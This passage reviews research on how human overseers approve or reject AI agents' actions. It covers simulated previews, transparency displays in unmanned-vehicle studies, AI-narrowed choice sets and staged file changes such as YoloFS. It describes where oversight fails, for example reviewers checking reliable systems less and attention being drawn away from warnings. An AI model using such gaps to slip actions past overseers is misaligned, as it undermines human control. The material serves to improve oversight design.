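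A simpler solution is to print the answer, such as "B is larger in 85% of cases". Hullman and colleagues acknowledge that this is the best display for any specific question, but they tested general-purpose displays because a designer can't always predict what the viewer will ask. An approval screen has a more predictable purpose, so a printed comparison may often be enough. It would also be quicker to read than an animation. The typical participant watched 89 frames per screen, which takes about 36 seconds if the animation runs without a pause, and few overseers would spend that long on a routine prompt.

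### Ten draws and a rare disaster

Learning from draws has an obvious weakness, which is that a small sample can easily miss a rare event. Suppose an agent is about to clean up a database, and there is a 5% chance that it will delete records that cost $2,000 to restore. A backup costs $40. The expected loss without one is 0.05 × $2,000 = $100, so the backup is worth buying. If the overseer watches ten simulated runs, the chance that none of them contains the deletion is

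$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

About 60% of overseers would therefore see ten successful runs and no reason to pay for the backup. Another 32% would see the deletion once, which suggests a risk of 10%, and the remaining 9% or so would see it at least twice. None would see the true rate of 5%, because even one deletion in ten runs is twice that.

Showing more draws raises the chance of seeing a rare disaster, but slowly. If a disaster has a 5% chance of appearing in each draw, an overseer needs 59 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing it. People in the animation experiment typically watched 89 frames. An overseer who saw that many draws would miss the 5% disaster only about 1% of the time, but would miss a 1% disaster 41% of the time.

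People often stop well before that. In 2004, Ralph Hertwig and colleagues let participants sample from two gambles for as long as they liked, and they typically stopped after about 15 draws in total. Their choices matched the later half of their draws better than the earlier half, which suggests that recent outcomes had too much influence. Hau, Pleskac and colleagues (2008), in *The Description–Experience Gap in Risky Choice*, discuss the wider pattern that people choose differently when they sample outcomes than when they read the probabilities. People who sample tend to act as if rare events were less likely than they are. This is partly because their samples are small, but a smaller gap remains even when the samples are large.

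Designers can partly answer these objections. They can show the draws together on one screen, so that none is more recent than the others. They can run thousands of simulations in the background and print the frequency of an outcome beside the few draws they display, such as "records deleted in 5 of every 100 runs". They can also always include the worst outcome. But if it is one of ten pictures, it may look like a 10% risk, and the oil rig experiments suggest that people give too much weight to a single line that touches what they care about. Designers who include the worst outcome should therefore print its probability beside it.

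Hogarth and Soyer's result is also limited in scope because, as their subtitle indicates, they compared experience to "nontransparent" descriptions, which people don't readily understand. "There is a 5% chance that this will delete your records" is easy to understand, so simulated draws add little. They are more useful when the risk comes from several steps or conditions acting together. No number of draws can reveal a disaster that the agent's world model doesn't include.

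### When an AI's answers disagree

A language model can give different answers to the same question, and these answers are also draws of a kind. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) studied how people respond to seeing more than one. They asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, then gave them one, two or three AI-generated passages. Some passages gave the correct answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany. Participants then answered three questions about what they had read and rated the AI's ability.

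People who saw passages that disagreed thought less of the AI. On average, they understood about as much as people whose passages agreed, but disagreement was associated with better comprehension after adjustment for factors such as how many passages were correct. This association appeared with two passages but not with three. Several participants said the conflict made them stop and think.

The study also recorded whether people who had started with a different answer switched to the AI's. When all the passages agreed, or there was only one, 54 of 57 switched. When three passages disagreed, 38 of 54 switched to the majority's answer. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that disagreement encourages critical reading. But their figures can also be split by whether the AI was right:

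| | AI's answer was right | AI's answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Passages agreed, or only one | 36 of 38 switched (95%) | 18 of 19 switched (95%) |
| Two of three passages agreed | 27 of 38 switched (71%) | 11 of 16 switched (69%) |

Disagreement reduced people's reliance on the AI by about the same amount whether the AI was right or wrong, so it did not specifically reduce overreliance. The result is best treated as preliminary because the groups were small and the test was a single factual question answered by a 2023 model.

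In a more encouraging 2026 experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, seeing alternative analyses made people rely less on extreme results. Moving towards the middle was reasonable because those analyses were all defensible, but there is no sensible middle between Germany and the United Kingdom. If an agent predicts in one run that a command will delete a folder and in another that it won't, the overseer has no middle to move to either and needs to find out which prediction is right.

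Some of Lee's participants counted votes, including one who was confident in Germany because it came up in two of the three passages. This method works better when the errors are independent. If each answer has a separate 30% chance of being wrong, the majority of three is wrong about 22% of the time. If the answers share a misconception, as answers from one model often may, the majority can still be wrong 30% of the time, in which case three matching previews are no more reliable than one.

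## Choosing between two plans for unmanned vehicles

An overseer has to decide whether to allow an action, unlike someone who only reads forecasts and decides what to believe. Military researchers have studied this kind of decision in simulated missions, where a computer recommends a plan for unmanned vehicles and a person accepts or overrules it. These experiments are closer to supervising an AI agent than the studies of jam tables or hurricane maps, and some of them measured how often people caught the computer's mistakes.

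### Goals, reasons and projections

Much of this research uses a model from Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*. They call an agent transparent if its interface helps the operator understand what it intends, how well it is performing, what it will do next and why. The model takes Endsley's three levels of situation awareness and sorts the information an agent can display to match:

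- Level 1 covers the agent's current state, its goals and the action it proposes.
- Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints it considered.
- Level 3 covers what it expects to happen, how likely the plan is to succeed, and how uncertain these projections are.

For the sales manager's trip, "Buy flight, €190" is level 1. "The flight avoids the strike and lands before the meeting" is level 2, and "If the strike is called off, you lose the €190" is level 3. A preview mainly shows level 3 information for several options at once.

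Endsley's levels build on one another, but Chen and colleagues think operators may not always need all three of their transparency levels. An operator in a hurry might need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. Chen and colleagues also expect people to trust an unreliable agent less when they can see more about how it works, so they don't expect transparency to increase trust in general.

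Ideally, operators accept the agent's correct recommendations and reject its wrong ones. Researchers have to measure the two separately, because an operator who approves everything accepts every correct recommendation but also every wrong one.

### One recommendation and one alternative

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) had people direct a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For every mission, an automated planner recommended plan A and offered plan B as an alternative. Each participant completed 24 missions, eight with each of three displays. The planner recommended the wrong plan in three of every eight missions.

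The planner's mistakes came from missing information, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence. Before each mission, participants received four messages, two of them relevant. They might learn, for instance, that the commander cared more about covering a wide area than about speed. They could therefore have information that the planner lacked, as an overseer often does.

*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence department, describes the displays. The simplest gave only the plan. The next added the planner's reasons for preferring plan A, such as the vehicles' speed and coverage. These appeared in a text box and in a wheel-shaped graphic whose wedges showed how much each factor mattered. The fullest display also showed what the planner was unsure of, by making wedges and vehicle icons see-through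 and adding statements such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed."

The table gives the results. The last column is an added calculation that averages the other two, weighted by the five correct and three wrong recommendations.

| Display | Accepted A when A was right | Rejected A when A was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
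| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

Always accepting plan A would have been right 62.5% of the time, and people who saw only the plans did barely better. Adding reasons helped them accept good recommendations and reject bad ones. Adding uncertainty information made little difference to how often they accepted good recommendations, but it raised the share of bad ones they rejected by 14 percentage points. Each person saw only three bad recommendations per display, so that gain amounts to about two more rejected for every five people.

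The fuller displays didn't slow people down, and neither the NASA-TLX nor eye tracking showed a higher workload. Participants trusted the planner's decisions more with the fullest display than with the simplest, although the planner was wrong equally often with both. By Chen and colleagues' standard, more trust in an equally unreliable planner isn't a success in itself, but participants also rejected more of its mistakes with the fullest display, so they weren't trusting it blindly.

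The planner in this experiment was wrong far more often than anyone would tolerate in a product. With a better one, the operator's own mistakes start to matter more. Suppose the planner is right with probability *r*, and the operator accepts a share *a* of its correct recommendations and rejects a share *c* of its wrong ones. If rejecting a wrong plan always leads to the right one, the operator's decisions are more accurate than automatic approval only if

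$$ra + (1-r)c > r, \quad \text{that is,} \quad r < \frac{c}{1-a+c}$$

Based on the figures in the table, having an operator review plans is worthwhile until the planner is right about 70% of the time with the plan-only display, 84% with reasons, and 88% with reasons and uncertainty. Above those rates, the operator would reject more good plans than bad ones. This assumes that accepting a wrong plan is as serious as rejecting a right one. If it is ten times as serious, review with the fullest display is worthwhile until the planner is right about 99% of the time. The calculation also assumes that people would behave the same way with a better planner, but later research suggests they would check it less.

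The experiment also doesn't show how well people do when the preview itself is wrong, which matters because world models often predict the wrong screen. The planner's recommendations were often wrong, but the information it gave to support them was always accurate.

### Reasons, outcomes and doubts

Chen and colleagues put projected outcomes and uncertainty in the same level, but Mercado and colleagues added mainly uncertainty to the fullest display. The results from Mercado and colleagues are good evidence for giving reasons and showing uncertainty, but they provide little evidence about simulated outcomes.

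Other experiments that Bhaskara reviews did add projected outcomes, with mixed results. In a 2015 experiment by Wright and colleagues, participants guided a team of soldiers between checkpoints, choosing among three routes and trying to use as few resources as possible. The fullest display included a bar graph of how each choice would affect the resources needed for the whole mission, which is very close to a preview. When a robot accompanied the soldiers, people with the graph used less fuel than people who saw only basic information, but more than people who saw reasons without the graph, so adding the projections seems to have made their choices worse.

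Selkowitz and colleagues (2016) got a better result in a task that involved no choice between plans. Participants watched a simulation of a robot travelling with a squad of soldiers, with occasional pauses for test questions. Those who saw predicted outcomes as well as reasons scored higher than those who saw reasons alone on questions about why the robot was acting as it was and what would happen next. When the display also showed uncertainty, scores were no longer reliably better than with reasons alone.

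Stowers and colleagues came closest to separating the two kinds of information for a choice between plans in *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016). They gave people the reasons for plans A and B, then added each plan's likelihood of success, and finally added the uncertainty. People accepted correct recommendations most often with the fullest display, but they also rated it the least usable. Bhaskara notes that Stowers and colleagues did not report whether these differences were statistically significant.

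Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments, all of which added information in layers. Experiments of this kind can test the effect of adding projections to reasons, but not of showing projections without reasons. So they can't test Chen and colleagues' suggestion that a hurried operator would do well with only the action and its outcome.

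Mercado's encouraging result may not apply to every way of expressing uncertainty. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, people chose between vehicles with the help of a recommender that was right 75% of the time. Half the participants saw each recommendation labeled as "somewhat" or "highly" confident. The labels didn't improve decisions overall. When the system was less confident, people rejected more wrong recommendations but also more correct ones, and took longer. The disagreeing AI passages that Lee and colleagues tested had a similar effect.

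*Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) also found no benefit from confidence estimates, in a task about avoiding ship collisions. Telling people beforehand which facts the system used to make its recommendations did help. The difference may arise because "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed" identifies something the operator can look into, whereas "somewhat confident" gives her reason to worry but nothing specific to check. None of these experiments compared the two kinds of statement directly.

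### When the explanation can be wrong

In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023), Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues ran a harder test, in which the information behind a recommendation could also be wrong. Each of their 193 participants chose between two vehicles in 120 missions. The planner compared the vehicles on travel time, fuel and how easily others could spot them. It then adjusted these figures for hazards on the route, such as thunderstorms. Sometimes it left out a hazard or miscalculated its effect. Participants could catch these errors by checking the planner's figures against the map.

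All participants saw which vehicle the planner rated better on each measure, along with its final scores for both plans. Half also saw how much each hazard had changed the scores. The group with this extra detail accepted 94% of correct recommendations, compared with 88% for the other group. The researchers counted an acceptance only if the person had also judged correctly whether the planner's information was accurate. The group with the extra detail also took less time over correct decisions, averaging 13.5 seconds compared with 18, and had a lower NASA-TLX workload score, at 53.0 out of 100 compared with 57.6.

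Saving 4.5 seconds per mission would add up to about nine minutes over 120 missions. People can take less time even with more to read if the extra information spares them from working something out, and this display did some of the arithmetic for them.

But the extra detail didn't help people catch wrong recommendations. The researchers also varied the planner's reliability. Among people with the detailed display, those whose planner was reliable in 65% of missions rejected 76% of its wrong recommendations, while those whose planner was reliable in 90% of missions rejected only 65%. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people checked the more reliable planner less carefully, although the study didn't track what anyone looked at. Someone overseeing an agent that is nearly always right could easily do the same, and a more detailed preview may not help if they no longer read it closely.

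*Deciphering Automation Transparency*, a later study by Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues that included some of the same researchers, tested whether people need a recommendation at all. It separately varied the amount of information and whether people got a recommendation. People decided faster and more accurately with a recommendation. Extra information improved decisions only when there was a recommendation, although the researchers had expected it to help most when there wasn't one. People without a recommendation seemed to study the information more closely, but this didn't make them more accurate.

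This is a problem for He and Lim's proposal if it means showing the overseer several paths and leaving her to choose. She may need a suggested choice before the details help her much. But a suggestion also encourages anchoring, and the study doesn't show that marking one of an agent's options as recommended is safe. A designer could test the interface with and without recommendations, making some of the recommendations deliberately wrong.

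### More detail, no gain

Several studies found that added detail did nothing or made things worse. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), participants supervised a convoy of three vehicles while an agent suggested route changes. When participants had information only about their current route, seeing the agent's reason for a change, such as dense fog ahead, made them less likely to accept a bad suggestion. When the agent also said how old the report was, for example one hour, their acceptance of bad suggestions rose again. The report's age should matter, because fog can clear in an hour, but participants apparently didn't know how to interpret it.

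Wright and colleagues repeated the experiment but gave people information about both the current route and the suggested one. The agent's reasons had little effect on how often people accepted bad suggestions, and differences between individuals seemed to matter more. Overseers who can see the facts about both options may depend less on the agent's explanation.

In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (2015), Boyce, Chen and colleagues had 45 students monitor a robot that accompanied soldiers. One group saw the robot's current status, another also saw its reasons, and a third saw projections and uncertainty as well. The groups didn't differ significantly in situation awareness or workload, and trust rose during the experiment only in the group that saw reasons without projections. With about 15 people per group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

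A small sample is a less convincing explanation for the null result in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, where more detailed displays didn't help. Its 73 students each completed 150 missions, and the researchers had calculated that this would give them a 95% chance of detecting a small to medium effect on accuracy. When they pooled this result with their earlier experiments on the same task, however, more detail did improve accuracy, time and workload. More detail may well help on average, but a designer can't count on it to help on a given screen.

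### What the reviews find

Van de Merwe and colleagues started with 1,714 search results and kept 17 experiments. They see a general trend towards better performance and situation awareness with more transparency, without added workload, when people respond to an agent's proposals or supervise its work. But 12 of the 17 experiments used students or other people without expertise in the task, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176. "High transparency" can also mean showing uncertainty in one experiment, projected outcomes in another, and the steps of a calculation in a third, so a designer can't tell from the general trend what to display.

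Larger and stricter reviews have not settled whether transparency helps. According to *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, a 2026 paper, a meta-analysis of 89 experiments by Sargent and colleagues found that transparency reduced errors and improved speed, trust and situation awareness. The meta-analysis also found signs that transparency may make people rely too much on a system when it is wrong. Fahimeh Rajabiyazdi, who pooled ten studies, could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average.

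Part of the disagreement may come from combining different kinds of performance. If the system is usually right, a display that makes people more willing to follow it improves their overall score. But it can also lead them to catch fewer of the system's mistakes, which are often the cases that matter most to an overseer. Reviews would be more useful to overseers if they reported correct acceptances and correct rejections separately instead of as one average.

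### Attention taken from other work

One objection to all these displays is that reading an agent's projections takes time from other work. Chen and colleagues expected more information to raise the operator's workload, because there is more to read and process. They thought designers could offset part of this by having the computer, rather than the operator, calculate the chances of success.

Supporters can reply that workload rose in only two of the experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed. In one, eye tracking showed that people looked at the display for longer at a time. In the other, people gave higher NASA-TLX ratings, mainly for physical demand, which the researchers attributed to the extra reading. The evidence on decision times is less reassuring. Mercado and colleagues found no slowdown, but in a similar experiment with several unmanned vehicles, people took longer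 to respond to the agent's plans when the display showed more.

Workload doesn't measure what people fail to notice, which is the larger weakness in this reply. The clearest example comes from Skraaning and Jamieson, who tested displays with licensed operators in a nuclear control room simulator. In their first two experiments, operators got more information about the automation of individual components, some of it shown beside those components on the screen. They reported lower workload, responded faster when something went wrong and detected more deviations from normal operation.

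In Skraaning and Jamieson's third experiment, an automated agent ran the whole plant, and extra displays showed what it was doing. Operators reported the same workload as without those displays, but they detected fewer deviations and checked the system less often. The extra displays may have drawn their attention away from the plant. The automation also differed between the experiments, so these results can't be attributed to the layout alone.

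A made-up example shows how extra reading can do this kind of damage. Suppose an overseer has to watch another system while she approves an agent's actions, and each warning on that system stays visible for ten seconds. If she spends 20 uninterrupted seconds of every minute reading previews, she misses any warning that appears in the first ten of those seconds, or one in six. If she reads for 40 uninterrupted seconds, she misses any warning that appears in the first 30, or half of them. Doubling her reading time triples the number of warnings she misses, though she may not feel any busier.

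To test previews fairly, researchers should therefore give participants a second task and measure how well they do it, as some studies have. One experiment in van de Merwe's review had people monitor a robot squad member while spotting targets around it, and found that transparency had little effect on how accurately they spotted the targets. How much a display interferes with other work may depend on whether it is near the things people need to watch, and on whether it replaces some of their checking or only adds reading.

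### Options from two sources

In Mercado's experiment, the planner produced both plans and the operator only had to choose between them. He and Lim hope that a preview will also help the overseer discover what she wants, which may lead her to suggest her own path. An older experiment gives a reason to be careful about combining her ideas with the agent's.

In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Mica Endsley and David Kaber compared ways of dividing work between a person and a computer. They split a simulated control task into four functions: monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one, and carrying it out. Thirty people did the task with these functions divided in different ways, and the automation sometimes failed. Performance was significantly worse when the person and the computer generated options jointly than when either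 generated them alone.

This seems surprising, because two sources should produce a better list. People may have spent time thinking up options and then more time comparing them with the computer's, while the task kept moving. If so, the harm would be smaller with an agent that can wait. The sales manager can spend five minutes considering a night bus without anything else going wrong, but someone controlling a fast-changing process cannot.

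When the computer chose the plan instead, people reported lower workload and had better situation awareness, though their performance improved only slightly. This suggests that making more of the decisions themselves doesn't always help people understand a situation better. Not having to weigh the options may have left them more attention for the situation.

Automating the last step helped performance most, as long as the automation worked. But when it failed, people who hadn't been carrying out the actions were worse at recovering. Most overseers of AI agents are in that position, because the agent carries out the actions. A preview can help them choose a plan, but it doesn't give them practice at taking over when the plan goes wrong.

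## A wildfire game in which AI narrows the choices

The operators of unmanned vehicles could overrule the planner at any time, and sometimes did so when it was right. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tests a stricter arrangement. An AI scores every possible action, the system offers only those that score close to the best, and the person has to pick one of them. In a computer game, people who chose this way did much better than people without help, and slightly better than the AI playing alone.

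### One burning tile at a time

The game is played on a 10 by 10 grid of forest tiles, each healthy, burning or burnt. At each step the player puts out one burning tile, which then counts as burnt, and the fire spreads. A burning tile left alone goes out after three steps. When no tiles are burning, the player's score is the number of healthy tiles left.

Each healthy tile shows between one and nine trees, which stand for a density *p* between 0.1 and 0.9. At every step, each burning neighbour has that chance of setting the tile alight. With *k* burning neighbours, the tile therefore catches fire with probability

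$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

A tile with five trees and two burning neighbours has a 75% chance of catching fire, and putting out one neighbour lowers this to 50%. For a tile with one tree, the same action lowers the chance from 19% to 10%. The first tile looks more urgent, unless the fire can only reach a dense part of the forest through the second. A good player therefore has to think several steps ahead.

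The AI is a neural network trained on 150,000 simulated games. It scores each burning tile by estimating how much more of the forest will burn if the player treats that tile now and the AI plays the rest of the game.

The researchers recruited 1,600 people online, and each played ten games. Across these 16,000 games, they varied the margin, which sets how far below the best score a tile can be and still be offered. A margin of 1 let players choose any burning tile without the AI's help, while a margin of 0 left them little choice beyond the tile the AI scored highest.

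### Which tiles the player can choose

The system first scales the scores to lie between 0 and 1. The best tile is always available. Any other tile *a* is available if

$$q(a) + W \ge q_{\text{best}} - \varepsilon$$

where *q* is the scaled score, *ε* is the margin, and *W* is a small random boost that the system draws afresh at each step and adds to every score except the best.

Suppose the four highest scores are 1.00, 0.95, 0.88 and 0.40, and the margin is 0.10, so a tile needs at least 0.90 to be offered. Without a boost, the player can choose between the first two tiles. A boost of at least 0.02 adds the third. The fourth would need a boost of 0.50, which practically never happens because the boost is the absolute value of a normally distributed number with a standard deviation of 0.01.

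The boost is meant to help the researchers find the best margin, not to help the player. The table uses that distribution to show how the third tile's chances depend on the margin.

| Margin | Boost the third tile needs | Chance that the player can choose it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.3% |
| 0.10 | 0.02 | 5% |
| 0.11 | 0.01 | 32% |
| 0.12 | none | 100% |

The boost makes the chance change gradually with the margin, rather than jump from 0 to 100% at a margin of 0.12. The average result therefore changes gradually too, so testing one margin also gives some information about nearby margins.

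The search algorithm uses this to avoid testing every margin equally. It splits the range from 0 to 1 in half, tries the midpoint of each half in a few games, and compares the averages. It drops any interval that is too far behind the best one, splits the rest in half, and repeats. In the version the researchers ran, the number of games per midpoint quadrupled each round, from 4 to 16 to 64, so most of the games were used to compare the best margins.

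Straitouri and colleagues ran this search on recordings of games people had already played. It found the best margin and needed fewer games than a search that tested 100 equal intervals. But it still needs a lot of data. One run had a budget of 30,000 games, almost twice as many as people had played, so it must have reused some. The researchers also proved a limit on how fast the average result can change with the margin, but for this game the limit is too loose to rule anything out. They instead gave the search a much smaller limit, which worked on their data but which their proof doesn't cover.

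### How a weaker player can help a stronger one

Players did best with margins between 0.08 and 0.12, earning 29.65% more reward than people playing alone and 2.31% more than the AI alone. The reward is roughly minus one for each tile that catches fire, so more reward means fewer tiles lost. If people playing alone lost 40 tiles in an average game (an invented figure), players using the system would lose about 28.1 and the AI alone about 28.8.

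The AI playing alone would therefore have achieved about 94% of the gain, and the human players added the rest, about two-thirds of a tile per game in this example. The difference was statistically significant, but the researchers seem to have used the same games to pick the best margins and to measure the gain, which tends to exaggerate a small advantage. However, several other margins also beat the AI.

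A much weaker player can still improve on the AI's results, as an invented example shows. In 100 turns on her own, a player makes 20 blunders that lose two tiles each, and finds ten moves that each save one tile more than the AI's top-scored move. She finishes 30 tiles behind the AI. When the system narrows her choices, it removes the blunders, because the AI scores them far below its top move. Six of her ten better moves are still available, which saves six tiles. She also makes eight wrong choices between tiles with similar scores, which lose half a tile each, or four in total, so she finishes two tiles ahead of the AI.

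A wider margin would allow more of her good ideas but also more of her blunders, and a margin near zero would allow neither. That would explain why a fairly small margin worked best, but the researchers didn't test this explanation, and they write that what caused the gain needs more study. It would be useful to compare the players with a program that picks at random from the same tiles. If the program did as well, the players' judgement would have added nothing.

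### From labels to actions

The idea of narrowing people's choices comes from classification, in which a program assigns a label such as "dog" to something like a photo. The program can give a prediction set, a list of labels that might be right, instead of a single label. A method called conformal prediction determines the length of the list.

Suppose a designer has 99 photos with known labels and wants the list to include the right label at least 90% of the time. She looks up the probability the classifier gave to each photo's right label and finds the highest level that 90 of the 99 reach. If that level is 0.20, the system lists every label with a probability of at least 0.20. A photo that the classifier rates as 55% cat, 30% dog and 10% bear gets the list "cat, dog". The 90% holds on average as long as new photos resemble the 99. The list may have one label for an easy photo and several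 for a difficult one, so people can also use its length to judge how certain the classifier is.

The wildfire system also uses a list, but it doesn't guarantee that the list will include the best tile 90% of the time, or at any other fixed rate. Its margin is the one that gave the best average result.

*Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (Straitouri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposed making experts choose from a prediction set, but tested this only in simulations. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) tested it with 2,751 people, who sorted distorted photos into 16 categories. People working alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier 84.8%. The strict version of the system required people to choose from the set, while the lenient version also let them click "Other" and pick any label.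 People were more accurate with the strict version at every setting that performed reasonably well.

The researchers explain this by noting that, in the lenient version, people found a right answer that was missing from the set less often than they gave a wrong answer when the set included the right one. This comparison doesn't fully support their explanation, because some of those wrong answers came from within the set, and people could make the same mistake in the strict version. The study also found that people did better with smaller sets, provided the set included the right label and the photo wasn't too easy. This resembles choice overload, but here the researchers could score the answers.

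Other researchers have tested prediction sets that people are free to ignore. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, gave 450 people one of three tasks: recognising objects in photos, naming the emotion in online comments, or classifying names in sentences. Some got no help, some got the classifier's top three labels, and some got a set whose length varied with the classifier's confidence. The two kinds of list included the right label about equally often, but people were more accurate with the varying sets on all three tasks, though not consistently faster.

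In two of the three tasks, however, people with a varying set still did worse than the classifier alone. In the emotion task, they were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the classifier's first choice. This supports the case for limiting people's freedom to choose, or for leaving them out of such decisions.

### When the right answer is missing

A strict system can also cause what *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) calls counterfactual harm, in which a person who would have been right alone gets the answer wrong with the system. If a smaller set never makes a person worse at finding a right label that it contains, this happens only when the system has removed the right label. On the distorted photos, every setting that restricted people at all caused some harm, and the settings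 with the best average accuracy caused it in more than 1% of cases. At that rate, an overseer who made a thousand decisions would face more than ten in which she knew the right answer but couldn't choose it. The study counts all mistakes as equally bad, but some of an overseer's mistakes could be much worse than others, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

The danger grows when the AI gets input of a kind it wasn't trained on. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 600 people labeled photos from 1,000 categories and could ignore the AI. Some photos had added blur, snow or frost that the classifier handled badly. The table shows people's accuracy on the hardest of these photos, by the length of the prediction set.

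| Average length of the set | No AI | Top label only | Top ten labels | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 labels | 24% | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| 91 labels | 52% | 41% | 30% | 51% |

In the first row, the prediction set clearly helped, even though people had to look through about 30 labels. In the second row, people did just as well without AI, and the top ten labels made them much worse, probably because those labels included the right one only about 20% of the time. Forcing people to choose from a list limits their accuracy to how often the list includes the right label. If they had been forced to choose from these ten, at most about 20% of their answers could have been right, compared with 52% when they worked alone.

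The sales manager could run into the same problem. If her agent has no information about the rail strike, it may score the train far above everything else and offer only that. She knows about the strike but can't choose the flight. The players in the wildfire game had no such advantage over the AI, which had the whole board as input too. Overseers often know things that are missing from their agents' information, so a strict limit would hurt them more. *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets* (2026) proves that there is always a best way to act within the limits a system sets, as long as it leaves at least one action at each step. But the best permitted way to act may still be far worse than taking an action the system has removed.

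### A margin for an agent's options

To use this system for an AI agent, a designer would first have to find the right margin, which took thousands of games with known scores in the wildfire game. That game has fixed rules and gives a result quickly. An overseer's decisions about travel, files and payments have little in common, and many never get a score. Straitouri and colleagues call the wildfire game a toy game and say that other tasks need testing. They also note that a separate margin for each situation might work better than one for the whole game.

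The scaling could also let an option that nobody would choose change which others the overseer can consider. Suppose an agent has three options that cost €100, €110 and €120, and the system rescales the scores for each decision. The scaled scores are 1.00, 0.50 and 0, so with a margin of 0.10 the overseer sees only the first. If the agent adds an option at €1,000, the first three score 1.00, 0.99 and 0.98, and she sees all three. A margin in euros would avoid this.

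The players also saw no scores or simulated outcomes, such as a forecast of where the fire would go. The available tiles were bright and the others faded. The study therefore supports using predictions to shorten a list of options, but it didn't test showing those predictions to people. An agent could narrow its options and then preview the two or three that remain, but the study doesn't show whether the previews would add any benefit. It also doesn't report how long players took or how hard they found the game, so it can't show whether having fewer choices reduced their effort.

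Designers can also influence people's choices without removing any. *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* describes an algorithm that finds good practices in records of past decisions and passes them on as short tips. An overseer could ignore a tip when she knows better, though the classification studies suggest she would also ignore some good ones.

If only one option survives the narrowing, the overseer has nothing to decide, and asking her wastes her time. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) examines when an agent should ask for help. Its method estimates the chance that help would substantially improve the agent's output, and the agent asks when that chance is above a threshold. The method adjusts the threshold to limit how often the agent goes ahead alone when help would have made a difference. The agent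 also asks occasionally when the estimate is low, because otherwise it would never learn what it had missed. In tests on medical diagnosis, database questions, household planning and mathematics, an agent using this method asked for help far less often than one that decided for itself, and it missed useful help at a similar or lower rate.

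## Dry runs, staged changes and ignored approval prompts

The wildfire system relied on a neural network's estimates, and world models also have to predict what the next screen will look like. An agent that works on files or database records can often avoid prediction by making its changes in a safe copy and showing the overseer what changed.

Suppose an agent is about to delete inactive customers from a company's database. The command looks the same whether it deletes 12 customers or 4,000, so an overseer who sees only the command can't tell how many it will delete. Running it on a copy of the database shows how many customers would be deleted and which ones. In a dry run, the agent then discards the copy and, if the overseer approves, runs the command again on the real database. With staging, the system saves the results and, if the overseer approves, applies exactly those. Staging is safer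 when a second run might give a different result, for instance because more customers have become inactive overnight. Some systems instead let the agent change the real data immediately but save the earlier state so that the overseer can undo the changes.

### A list of changed files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* proposes a file system called YoloFS that stages everything an agent does to a user's files. The agent sees its changes as if they had been applied, but the original files stay untouched. At the end, the user gets a list of the files the agent added, modified, deleted or renamed. In one example, the list shows that a script added a stranger's key to the file that controls who can log in to the computer, which the user couldn't have guessed from the command. The user can then apply the changes, discard them or leave them for later, but the agent can't apply them itself.

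YoloFS also saves a snapshot after each command and shows the agent what the command changed. The researchers tested this on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that deleted documentation. The coding agent Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks without YoloFS, but noticed and reversed it in eight with YoloFS. In the other three, it mistook the damage for part of the job. For example, one script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original.

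Those three changes were still staged, so a user could have rejected them. But a program answered the prompts instead of users, so the test doesn't show whether a person would have spotted the deleted folder. The lists were also short, because the projects had between 10 and 41 lines of code. In a separate speed test on the code of the Linux operating system, YoloFS applied changes to more than 100,000 files. No one could read through a list that long to find the one deletion that matters.

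A staging area normally shows one finished result. To let the overseer compare several options, an agent could carry out each one in its own copy of the files and list what changed. These outcomes would be more reliable than predictions, but she would still have to compare them, and lists of changed files are harder to compare than prices and arrival times.

### GitLab's proposal to ask afterwards

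GitLab, whose platform software teams use to store code and track bugs, has considered asking for consent at two different points. Its *UX Proposal* on flow action approvals has the user decide mostly before the run. In an invented example, an engineer named Maya starts an agent to analyse a bug and post a plan as a comment. She sees a list of the tools it can use and blocks one that creates new issues (entries in the bug tracker). Four minutes later, the agent pauses to ask whether it may close 47 old issues, a request Maya could not have predicted from the list of tools.

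GitLab's 2026 *UX Proposal* on speculative execution moves approval to the end of the run. The agent works without asking, reading real data but storing every change separately. The user then opens a page that lists the changes and can approve all, some or none of them. GitLab's example has three changes: a comment on one issue, a new issue, and a code edit that adds 14 lines and removes three. GitLab would send notifications and trigger follow-up jobs only after the user approves.

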